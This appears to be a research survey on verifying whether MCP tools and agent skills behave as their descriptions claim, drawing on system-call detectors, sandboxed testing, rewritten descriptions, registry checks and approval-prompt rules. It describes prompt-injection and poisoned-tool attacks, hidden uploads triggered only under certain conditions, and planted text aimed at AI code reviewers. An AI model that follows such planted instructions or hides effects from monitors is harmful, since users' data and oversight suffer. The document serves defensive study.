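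King and colleagues give an example of such a log from a simulated theft. A program opens a file of cloud-service credentials, reads 412 bytes, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes, all in about five milliseconds. But you can't tell from system calls alone what a connection is for. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) point out in *ToolGuardian* that it could be a normal request to an online service or a secret upload. The tool's description helps to tell these apart, since a weather tool needs to contact an outside service and a local converter doesn't.

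Ravindran and Deochake tested this kind of comparison on 16 tools, eight of which were malicious copies that kept the original descriptions. Their system turns the description, the system calls and the effects seen in trial runs into a list of facts, including any mismatch between declared and observed behaviour. It then applies written rules to decide whether to admit the tool. The best version classified 88% of the tools correctly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86. These figures imply that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and blocked no harmless ones. Adding source-code evidence exposed more dangerous behaviour but also caused the system to block more harmless tools that had powerful functions. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate error rates reliably.

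In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared declared and observed network use in 33 real MCP projects. Four of them showed signs of network use that the tools' names, descriptions and inputs hadn't suggested. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside host supporting browser software. That may have been routine traffic, and the researchers caution that their own labelling could explain some of the four cases. Still, if a client's classification scheme counted outside contact, relying on the description would have put the desktop tool in the wrong class.

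The same comparison works for files. The system in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) infers which files each tool should be able to reach, then runs the server and checks which files it accesses. It looks mainly for tools that an attacker could misuse through their inputs, not for dishonest authors.

A suspicious-looking command is weaker evidence than a recorded effect. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that checks coding agents' own statements about their commands. It gives the example of a command to delete a file that doesn't exist, which changes nothing. A script can also change files without containing any word that looks dangerous. The system therefore only issues a warning for suspicious wording, and treats a contradiction as proven only when it observes the effect.

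### System calls as evidence of an attack

King and colleagues' Agent Cross-Layer Evidence study, from September 2026, measured how much system calls add to the records an agent's software already keeps. In each of its 4,047 sessions, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on one task in a fresh container. The 17 threat models include tampered MCP servers, files and web pages with planted instructions, and users who ask for something harmful.

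The researchers kept application records and an operating-system log for each session. The application records contain the tool list, the user's request and a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. The operating-system log covers 15 types of system call made by the agent and its tools, and averages about 3,500 events per session.

The researchers counted a session as malicious only if the evidence contained the attack's expected effect, as it did in 1,358 sessions. They counted another 2,293 as non-malicious, including 1,002 in which the agent never used the tampered tool or content. They left out 396 sessions in which the agent did use it but the expected effect didn't appear. The scores therefore apply to attacks that leave a recognisable trace.

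Ten detectors rated the sessions using the application records, the system calls or both. The table shows their scores on attack families that weren't in the training data or examples. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random non-malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Application records | System calls | Both |
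|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

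The first four are statistical models that work from counts, such as the number of files opened. The others are language models that read a text version of the evidence. All ten did better with system calls than with application records, and seven did best with both. Scores were higher when the detectors had already seen the same families of attack. XGBoost, for example, reached 0.922 with application records, 0.931 with system calls and 0.988 with both.

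King and colleagues also broke the results down into 12 types of attack, this time with familiar families and an average over the ten detectors. They treated a score below 0.75 as too weak to be useful. Application records fell below that level for four types and system calls for two:

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
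| Corrupting an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with the structure of tool definitions | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Planting text in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Secret copying is the closest of these to an understated description. The tool does what the user asked, but the transcript never shows it reading credentials or writing the copy. Text planted in a retrieved document has the opposite profile, because it changes what the agent reads and writes but needs no unusual system calls. The audit-log result is shaky because it rests on only 11 malicious sessions. Three other kinds of attack left no trace in either record: changing only the content of a tool's answer, hiding information in the timing of calls, and hiding it in blank spaces.

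System calls scored only 0.794 on attacks that redirected data to another network address. The median agent session contacted 11 outside addresses whether or not it was malicious, so one more connection doesn't stand out. A single outside connection would stand out if a tester ran the local PDF converter by itself.

The study's detectors look for malicious sessions, and none of them checks whether a tool's behaviour matches its description. The study's logs can link a system call to a session but not reliably to a single tool call. The detectors' scores show that system calls contain useful evidence, but not how often a monitor would find a misdescribed tool.

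Observed behaviour is of little use without a good idea of what is normal. When King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used monitor for Linux systems, every session triggered at least one. The rules were written for servers, where starting a command shell or creating a hidden file is unusual, but the agent's software does both routinely.

An appendix compares four of the detectors with Cisco's tool-list scanner on the sessions with MCP servers. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 16.3%. The four detectors caught between 73.2% and 98.1%, with false-alarm rates between 2.6% and 7.3%. They also caught at least 74.8% of the 615 attacks that the scanner had missed. The comparison favours the detectors because they had learned from examples of the same kinds of attack. The detectors also judged each session after it had ended, too late to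 stop a file from being stolen, whereas a scanner can warn the user before the tool runs.

The detectors may do worse outside the conditions of the study. Llama's score fell from 0.922 to 0.759 when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it, so it had relied heavily on those details. They also tested four detectors on 592 sessions from a different model and agent program, using types of attack that were in the detectors' training data. Three detectors averaged 0.842 or higher, but TabPFN averaged 0.662. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the first agent program always created and the second often didn't.

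### Running a task with and without a skill

SkillSentry, a system from August 2026, does compare advertised functions with observed effects, but for agent skills, not MCP tools. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, describe a procedure that would handle a skill for converting PDFs roughly as follows:

1. A language model works out what the advertised task requires, such as reading the chosen PDF and writing a text file.
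2. It reads the package for behaviour that might go further, such as a search for passwords, and plans a test for each case.
3. The system sets up two matching environments and adds a decoy to one of them, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't need.
4. An agent does the task in each environment, once with the skill and once without it. The system discards any effect that also occurs without the skill.
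5. A final check keeps an effect only if it was completed, the package explains it and the advertised task doesn't require it.

The runs without the skill matter because an agent may open files or run commands on its own. Removing that comparison raised the average false-alarm rate from 3.24% to 10.0%.

They compared SkillSentry with seven scanner configurations that only read the package. The table shows the share of harmful skills that each one detected and the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flagged, on two benchmarks:

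| System | SkillTrustBench: detected | SkillTrustBench: false alarms | MalSkillBench: detected | MalSkillBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| Skill Vetter (OpenClaw) | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
| Skill Vetter (Hermes) | 97.0% | 42.9% | 97.6% | 9.2% |
| Cisco, with language model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |
| Cisco, data-flow analysis | 81.2% | 37.1% | 51.8% | 18.2% |
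| Cisco, default | 79.1% | 30.5% | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 91.2% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 20.9% |
| SkillSpector, static | 82.1% | 28.4% | 47.2% | 20.7% |

On SkillTrustBench, the scanners that detected as many harmful skills as SkillSentry also flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. SkillSentry's advantage is much less clear on MalSkillBench, where Skill Vetter running on OpenClaw detected more harmful skills with only slightly more false alarms.

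The gap widened when attackers had disguised the skills without changing what they did. Changing how code looks doesn't help an attacker much if the test still triggers the harmful effect. In four tests on disguised skills, neither version of Skill Vetter detected more than 22% of the harmful ones, while SkillSentry detected between 76% and 100%, with a false-alarm rate of zero to 18%.

A skill called Mission Control closely resembles a tool with a lowered risk class. It was advertised as a read-only monitoring dashboard, and Skill Vetter rated it normal, but its package included an optional setup script that let every account on the machine write to a shared log folder. SkillSentry created such a folder, ran the script and recorded the change in permissions, which didn't occur without the skill. According to its documentation, another skill asks before deleting temporary files, but its code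 deleted them without asking.

This evidence is slow to collect. On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill, compared with 2 to 51 seconds for the scanners. That may be acceptable for a registry that checks each new version once, but not for a client that has to decide while a user waits.

The basic comparison should carry over to tools, but the error rates may not. A skill works partly by instructing the agent, so a tester has to run the agent without the skill to separate the skill's effects from the agent's own behaviour. A local MCP server is a separate program, and a monitor can log its system calls directly, which should make its effects easier to attribute. Remote tools are much harder to check, because a tester usually has no source code and can't see the server's system calls. SkillSentry depends on reading the package to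 decide what to test, and without that guidance it found only 2% to 8% of the harmful skills in the researchers' tests.

### What an unobserved effect proves

If a tester sees the PDF converter contact an outside host, and the monitor has attributed the connection to the right program, then the converter can contact outside hosts. If the tester sees no connection, the converter may still make one on another occasion. In the notation used earlier, let Ψ_obs be the set of effects seen in testing. Every observed effect is an actual effect, so

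Ψ_obs ⊆ Ψ_act, and therefore R(Ψ_obs) ≤ R(Ψ_act)

Testing can therefore establish a tool's minimum risk class, but it can't rule out a higher one.

Suppose the converter normally works locally but uploads the file at random in 1 call out of 200. If p is the probability of an upload in one call and n is the number of independent test calls, the probability of seeing no upload is

P(no upload seen) = (1 − p)ⁿ

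With p = 1/200 and n = 100, this is 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. A tester who makes 100 calls will miss the upload 61% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the number of calls has to be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

which means 598 calls. If the upload happened once in 10,000 calls, the tester would need about 30,000. Put the other way round, 100 calls without an upload rule out only upload rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. A tool with a 3% rate could still leak 30 files in 1,000 calls.

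Tan and colleagues' results suggest that real tests miss a lot of behaviour even when nobody is hiding anything. In 19 of the 33 projects, the tools' own metadata indicated that they might use the network, but the test observed network use in only five of those. The other 14 may have needed a password, particular inputs or an outside account. A test that misses most declared network use is likely to miss much undeclared use as well.

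Many tools fail before they can be tested. Tan and colleagues tried to run 91 projects, but only 35 completed even a basic session, and most of the rest failed to build or start. Their deeper test also skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested deleting or writing, to avoid causing damage. Skipping these tools matters less for risk classification, because a tool with such a description should already be in a higher class.

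The calculation above assumes that hidden effects occur at random, but a hostile author can make the upload depend on a condition that the test doesn't meet. The probability of seeing the upload in testing is then zero, however many calls the tester makes under the same conditions. In the demonstration by Trail of Bits, for example, planted instructions took effect only after the user entered a particular phrase. Decoys and tests based on the source code make detection more likely, but only for conditions that the tester can find or guess.

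Test results should distinguish behaviour the test triggered from behaviour it never reached. SkillSentry has a separate "unresolved" verdict for skills whose suspicious code it couldn't trigger, and even its best verdict means only that it didn't verify any violation.

A clean result also applies only to the version the tester ran. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. These moves matter more for traffic checks, and installed clients receive no notice of them.

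Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems because it covers the version and conditions that matter to the user. However, it may detect an upload only after the file has been sent, unless the system also blocks unexpected connections.

### What encryption and remote servers hide

Most network traffic is encrypted. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, recorded what a network monitor could see of simulated traffic between agents and remote MCP servers. When the traffic was encrypted, the monitor could see the exchange that set up the connection, the addresses and ports, and the size and timing of the traffic. When a company's own gateway decrypted the traffic for inspection, the monitor could also read each request's type and inputs, including commands, database queries and file paths.

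Addresses and sizes are enough to catch the local PDF converter, since it shouldn't contact any outside host. They are much less useful for tools that have a good reason to send data. The malicious `postmark-mcp` package added a hidden recipient to emails it was supposed to send. A monitor that recorded only addresses and sizes would probably have detected nothing wrong, because the package was using an email service as expected. Someone would have had to read the request's contents to find the extra recipient.

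A monitor on the user's own computer can sometimes read data before it is encrypted. *AgentSight* (2025) combines this with a log of system calls, using an operating system feature that lets it observe programs without changing them. However, a program can scramble or compress data itself before sending it. The monitor would still record that the program had opened the PDF and sent something out, but it might not be able to show that what was sent came from the PDF.

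Local monitoring can't show what a remote server does with data. If the PDF converter runs on its author's machine, the user's computer sends a file and receives text, as the user would expect. The server could delete the file immediately, keep it for years or pass it to another company, and the traffic on the user's side would look the same. The user therefore can't test a claim such as "deletes files after conversion".

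Outsiders may not even be able to read a remote server's tool list. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), also by Sohail, reports on 179 remote servers from two registries, of which 76 were reachable. Of those 76, 63 (82.9%) required a login before they would list their tools, and only seven were open to an automated scanner. Logins keep out strangers, but also independent testers. A tester with an account could log in but would still see only the server's answers, not what it did to produce them.

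## Replacing, trusting or discounting the author's description

Checks on code and behaviour miss some mismatches, and outsiders can't run them on many remote servers, so a client still has to decide how to use the author's description. It can replace the description with one written from the code, accept it only from trusted authors, or use it to raise a tool's risk class but never to lower it.

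### Writing a new description from the code

An agent can't follow instructions planted in a description that it never reads. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, present a system that discards the author's description and writes a new one from the tool's source code. The system, published in April 2026, works in four steps:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows that function's calls through the project. A language model then cuts code that this tool can never reach. One charting function accepted style settings, for example, but the tool never passed it any, so a description that promised custom styles would have been wrong.
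2. It deletes all comments, shortens function and variable names to 20 characters, and has a model strip promotional words from the names.
3. A language model summarises the remaining code as a short description, a list of functions and a list of inputs.
4. The system turns each testable claim into a small task, has an agent carry it out, and asks a model whether the result supports the claim. It removes claims that fail.

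The last step caught an error in the description of `apply_formula`, a tool that writes formulas into spreadsheet cells. According to the first draft, the tool adds a missing equals sign at the start of a formula. When the agent omitted the sign, the tool returned an error, so the system changed the description to require it.

The researchers tested the system by giving an agent 208 tasks involving 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. The agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the tool authors' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have raised the second figure slightly. Still, discarding the authors' text did little harm, since at most two tasks succeeded only with the original descriptions, whichever model wrote the replacements.

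Generating a new description cost $0.013 and took about 26 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash, and cost $0.106 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A client or registry would pay this once per tool, and again for each new version it covered.

Ye and colleagues also collected seven published poisoned descriptions, including versions of the calculator and trivia tools described earlier. They read the new descriptions, without running an agent on them, and found none of the planted instructions or exaggerated claims. Seven is a small sample, but the result follows almost directly from the design, because the system removes the author's prose before the model writes the new description.

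Replacing the description can also help honest authors. The code of `apply_formula` blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its author's description didn't mention this. An agent using that description tried the tool, got an error, and wrote the same formula using a tool with weaker checks. The generated description included the restriction, so the agent could reject the task before calling any tool.

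An author could still try to influence the new description through the names in the code. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash play a dishonest author. Over 15 rounds it renamed parts of 12 tools to make them sound better, and an agent then chose between each renamed tool and the original. If the names made no difference, the agent would pick the renamed tool about 50% of the time. The actual rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4%, with no upward trend.

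The researchers conclude that the system is resilient, and the attacker did fail to make steady progress. But a dishonest author needs only one successful version, and in the attacker's best round the agent chose the renamed tools about two-thirds of the time. With only 12 tools, that rate may be partly due to chance. The test also measured how attractive the tools looked, not how safe they looked.

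The system's main limitation for risk classification is that Ye and colleagues assume the code isn't overtly malicious. They leave malicious code to antivirus software and code scanners, and they exclude remote tools and tools without available source code. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a harmful tool poses as a harmless one, such as the version of `count_words` that secretly uploads each document. Relying on scanners to catch such a tool is optimistic, because in the 2025 test of malicious servers described earlier, the better of two scanners caught seven of the ten servers with harmful code inside a tool.

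The fourth step could even remove a correct warning. Suppose the model notices the upload in `count_words` and mentions it in the new description. The system tests claims against the agent's tool calls and their results, but this tool returns only a word count. The system treats claims it can't test by running the tool as less important and drops them. A version built for risk classification would have to keep such claims, or test them with a monitor that records network connections.

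One experiment suggests that generated descriptions convey missing features better than missing safeguards. The researchers made weaker copies of 12 tools and had an agent choose between each copy and the original based on generated descriptions of both. The agent chose copies that lacked one feature 18.8% of the time and copies that lacked security checks 41.6% of the time.

### Trusting some authors

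A client without the source code can still consider who wrote a description. The Model Context Protocol's developers argued about this when they first considered annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with a hint it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title.

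Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post describes the compromise adopted in the specification. All annotations are hints, clients should distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

The post itself comes close to Hosmer's position on the hints that matter most for approval. A title is useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad label. But a read-only hint mainly lets a client skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the hint is true.

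Trusting the author's description is easiest to justify inside a company that runs its own MCP servers. The company knows who wrote each tool, can read the code, and can hold the author responsible for a false hint. Asking employees to confirm every lookup in its database would add little protection.

Some companies review tools from outside authors before listing them. Anthropic's review criteria require every tool to have a title, the applicable read-only or destructive hint, and a description that matches the tool's behaviour. In Claude, tools marked read-only can run without the user confirming each call, while those marked destructive always prompt for confirmation. The review has to catch false read-only hints because a user may never see a call to a tool that carries one.

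OpenAI asks developers who submit an app to explain why each annotation fits the tool's behaviour, and the explanation can't override the annotation. OpenAI's developer documentation lists wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting plugins. In a forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, one developer quoted a rejection notice stating that one or more annotations didn't appear to match the tool's behaviour. OpenAI evidently compares annotations with behaviour in some way, but neither company's criteria include an error rate.

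A single decision to trust a publisher can cover many tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, one publisher supplied 44,227 (45.0%), each with all four hints filled in. Most of these tools had the same four values, which suggests that they came from a template. A mistake in that template could cause a client that trusted the publisher to misclassify thousands of tools.

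### What registries and fixed versions prove

Registries can supply reasons to trust a tool, but they check different things:

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher name | The publisher controls the named account or web domain | Whether the tool matches its description |
| Fixed definition | The description and hints haven't changed since approval | Whether the code has changed, or ever matched |
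| Fixed code version | The code is the version that someone reviewed | Whether the reviewer missed anything |
| Hints checked against code | The reviewer found no contradiction | Hidden effects, later versions and remote servers |

The official MCP registry provides only the first of these. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it links each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they own, and leaves security scanning to package registries and other directories. This would stop a stranger from publishing under Postmark's web domain, but not from copying Postmark's code and publishing it under another name.

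Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says users of the registry should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware and spam, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. The policy's examples of spam include a server whose description is full of marketing copy and unrelated to the code. A description that understates what a tool does wouldn't match that example, because the function it states is real.

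A client can pin a tool's definition by saving the text the user approved and asking for approval again if the text changes. This would have exposed the trivia tool whose description had instructions planted in it after approval. It wouldn't have helped with `postmark-mcp`, where the theft began with a change to the code alone. Honest authors also revise their descriptions, so users would have to reapprove some tools after harmless updates.

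Pinning the code to an exact version closes more of the gap. Docker (2025), which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, ties each server it builds to a specific commit, or exact revision of the source code. The commit's identifier is a long string calculated from its contents, so nobody can swap in different code under the same identifier. Version labels such as "latest" don't prevent this, because their owners can point them at new code.

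Each night an automated process looks for newer revisions and proposes them as updates. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine the changes, and people make the final decision. A finding that the agents rate as critical blocks the update. When Docker described the process in December 2025, the agents had found logic errors with security implications but no malicious code. Because that record includes no known malicious examples, it doesn't show how well the agents would detect malicious code. Docker also planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system, which would make the AI review's error rate more important.

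Stacklok (2026), a company that sells software for managing MCP servers, argues that a registry should check each tool's annotations against its source code. Clients could then skip prompts for verified read-only tools and apply MCP's cautious defaults to everything else. One careful review could serve thousands of users, few of whom would read the code themselves.

Stacklok calls for proof that a read-only tool never changes outside data. That is a high standard, since even the best published code checker missed some ordinary mismatches. It's also unclear how far the company has got with this check, because its post describes it as a natural next step in one passage and as a feature of its registry in another, and gives no error rates.

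People who build defences have given registries relatively little attention. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on MCP systems by the component best placed to stop them, then compared the result with existing defences. The defences concentrated on individual tools, leaving persistent gaps in client applications, network connections and the software supply chain, which includes registries.

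### Letting the author's word only raise the class

A client can also use a description without trusting its author. Authors have an obvious motive to make a harmful tool look safe, but little to gain from making a safe tool look harmful. A warning is therefore more believable than a reassurance. Under a raise-only rule, the client accepts the warning and ignores the reassurance:

final class = max(B, A)

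A is the class the author's description and hints imply, and B is the class the client assigns without the author's help. Whatever the author writes, the final class can't fall below B. If a scheme rates several kinds of risk, such as changes to files and contact with outside systems, the client can take the higher of the two ratings for each kind.

If the client knows nothing else about a tool, B has to be the highest class, and the rule amounts to asking about everything. To lower B safely, the client needs evidence that the author doesn't control, and the most useful kind is an enforced limit. A read-only hint can inform a decision but can't stop the tool from deleting a file, whereas a sandbox that blocks writes to the disk can. Model Context Protocol's post makes the same distinction, assigning guarantees against data theft to sandboxes and network controls.

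Testing can establish only a tool's minimum class, while a limit sets a maximum. Let Ψ_limit be the set of effects that the limits leave possible, and Ψ_run the set of effects the tool has when it runs inside them. As long as the limits hold,

Ψ_run ⊆ Ψ_limit, and therefore R(Ψ_run) ≤ R(Ψ_limit)

Limits on a tool's access apply whether the tool is honest or hostile, and nobody has to read its code to set them. Docker limits its AI reviewers in this way because the code they review might contain instructions aimed at them. The reviewers run without direct internet access, credentials or permission to change the code. Planted text might still trick a reviewer into approving a bad update, but the reviewer can't send out Docker's passwords.

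The table shows how the rule applies to `count_words`, which its author says only counts the words in a document. The last column shows what the version with a hidden upload could do.

| Limits on the tool | Client's class (B) | Author's class (A) | What the client does | Uploading version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Destructive, external | Read, local | Asks before each call | Uploads the document if the user agrees |
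| Can read the project folder, but can't write or use the network | Read, local | Read, local | Runs the tool without asking | Counts the words, but the upload fails |
| Can read and change the project folder, but can't use the network | Write, local | Read, local | Runs the tool and shows a notice | Counts the words, but the upload fails |
| As above, but the description now says the tool deletes each document after counting | Write, local | Destructive, local | Asks before each call | Counts and deletes if the user agrees, but the upload fails |

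In the first row, the prompt offers weak protection because the user sees a harmless description and a file path, and has no reason to refuse. The network limit in the second row stops the upload even if no one suspects it, and the user sees fewer prompts.

The third and fourth rows involve a judgement about B. A tool that can change the project folder could also delete everything in it, so a strict client would set B to destructive. A client that can restore lost files from backups might choose the write class instead. In that case, the author's honest warning brings back the prompt.

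OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, describes a similar division. A sandbox determines what the agent's commands can do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex asks the user for approval. By default, commands have no network access and can write only within the active workspace. If the user turns on both network access and the optional network rules, commands can reach only approved destinations. OpenAI uses such rules when its own staff run Codex, which needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar domain.

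Codex also follows the rule that a hint can raise a tool's risk level, always asking for approval if a tool has a destructive hint, even if it has a read-only hint too. But it also lets hints lower the risk level. Yao and colleagues found that its command-line version skips the prompt for tools marked as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed system. VS Code skips prompts for sandboxed servers, which is consistent with the raise-only rule, but it also breaks the rule by skipping them for tools marked read-only. In 39 of the 41 open-source clients and agent-building kits that Yao and colleagues examined, a destructive hint didn't change how an ordinary call was handled.

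Enforced limits help least when a tool needs the same access to do its job as it would to cause harm, as with `postmark-mcp`, or when it runs on a remote server, where a sandbox on the user's computer can't restrict it. For such tools, B stays high and the client keeps prompting the user.

### The price in approvals

Cautious rules give users many approval prompts even when tool authors are honest. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of tools with 25 open-source applications and calculated how often a person would have to approve a call. The first two rows below are their results. The third row follows from the raise-only rule when the client has no enforced limits or other evidence.

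| Rule | Destructive tools that run with no approval step | Harmless tools that trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Ask unless a hint marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Raise-only, with no limits | 0% | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second rule, which still accepts authors' claims that their tools are safe. The raise-only rule removes the remaining 5.4% but adds prompts for the last 17.4% of harmless tools. That 5.4% could matter more than its size suggests, because a hostile author would deliberately put a tool there. Having every application relay servers' questions to the user would achieve much less, because most destructive tools never send any. The call would still run with no approval step in 56.7% of the pairings with a destructive tool. If authors instead made every destructive tool refuse to run until a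 person had agreed, none would run unapproved, but 71.0% of these pairings would end in a refusal, because most applications don't show users such questions.

The harmless tools in this comparison had names, hints or code that made them look possibly destructive, so they don't represent ordinary lookups. Trofimov and Novikov's census gives a better idea of how many tools the raise-only rule would affect. At least 52.8% of the tools, or about 51,900, were marked read-only. Leaving out the largest publisher reduces the share to 26.0%. Without limits, a raise-only client would ask about all of these tools, although most are probably as harmless as their authors claim. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked destructive, so authors' warnings would seldom raise a tool's class.

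The number of prompts also depends on how often an agent calls each tool. If an agent uses `count_words` on 50 documents, a raise-only client with no limits prompts the user 50 times, while one that runs the tool in a read-only sandbox without network access never prompts. In a forum thread called *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, developers complained that ChatGPT labelled their read-only tools "write" and required confirmation for every use. One called it "really tedious". Users can often stop the prompts by choosing "always allow", but this removes the protection for that tool.

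Codex offers another way to reduce interruptions. Users can send approval requests to a reviewing AI agent, which checks for problems such as data theft and destructive actions. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests if the policy allows them, and it refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. This could make a raise-only rule much less disruptive, provided the reviewer has better evidence than the tool's description. Without that evidence, a misleading description could fool the reviewer into approving a call that the rule would otherwise have sent to a person.
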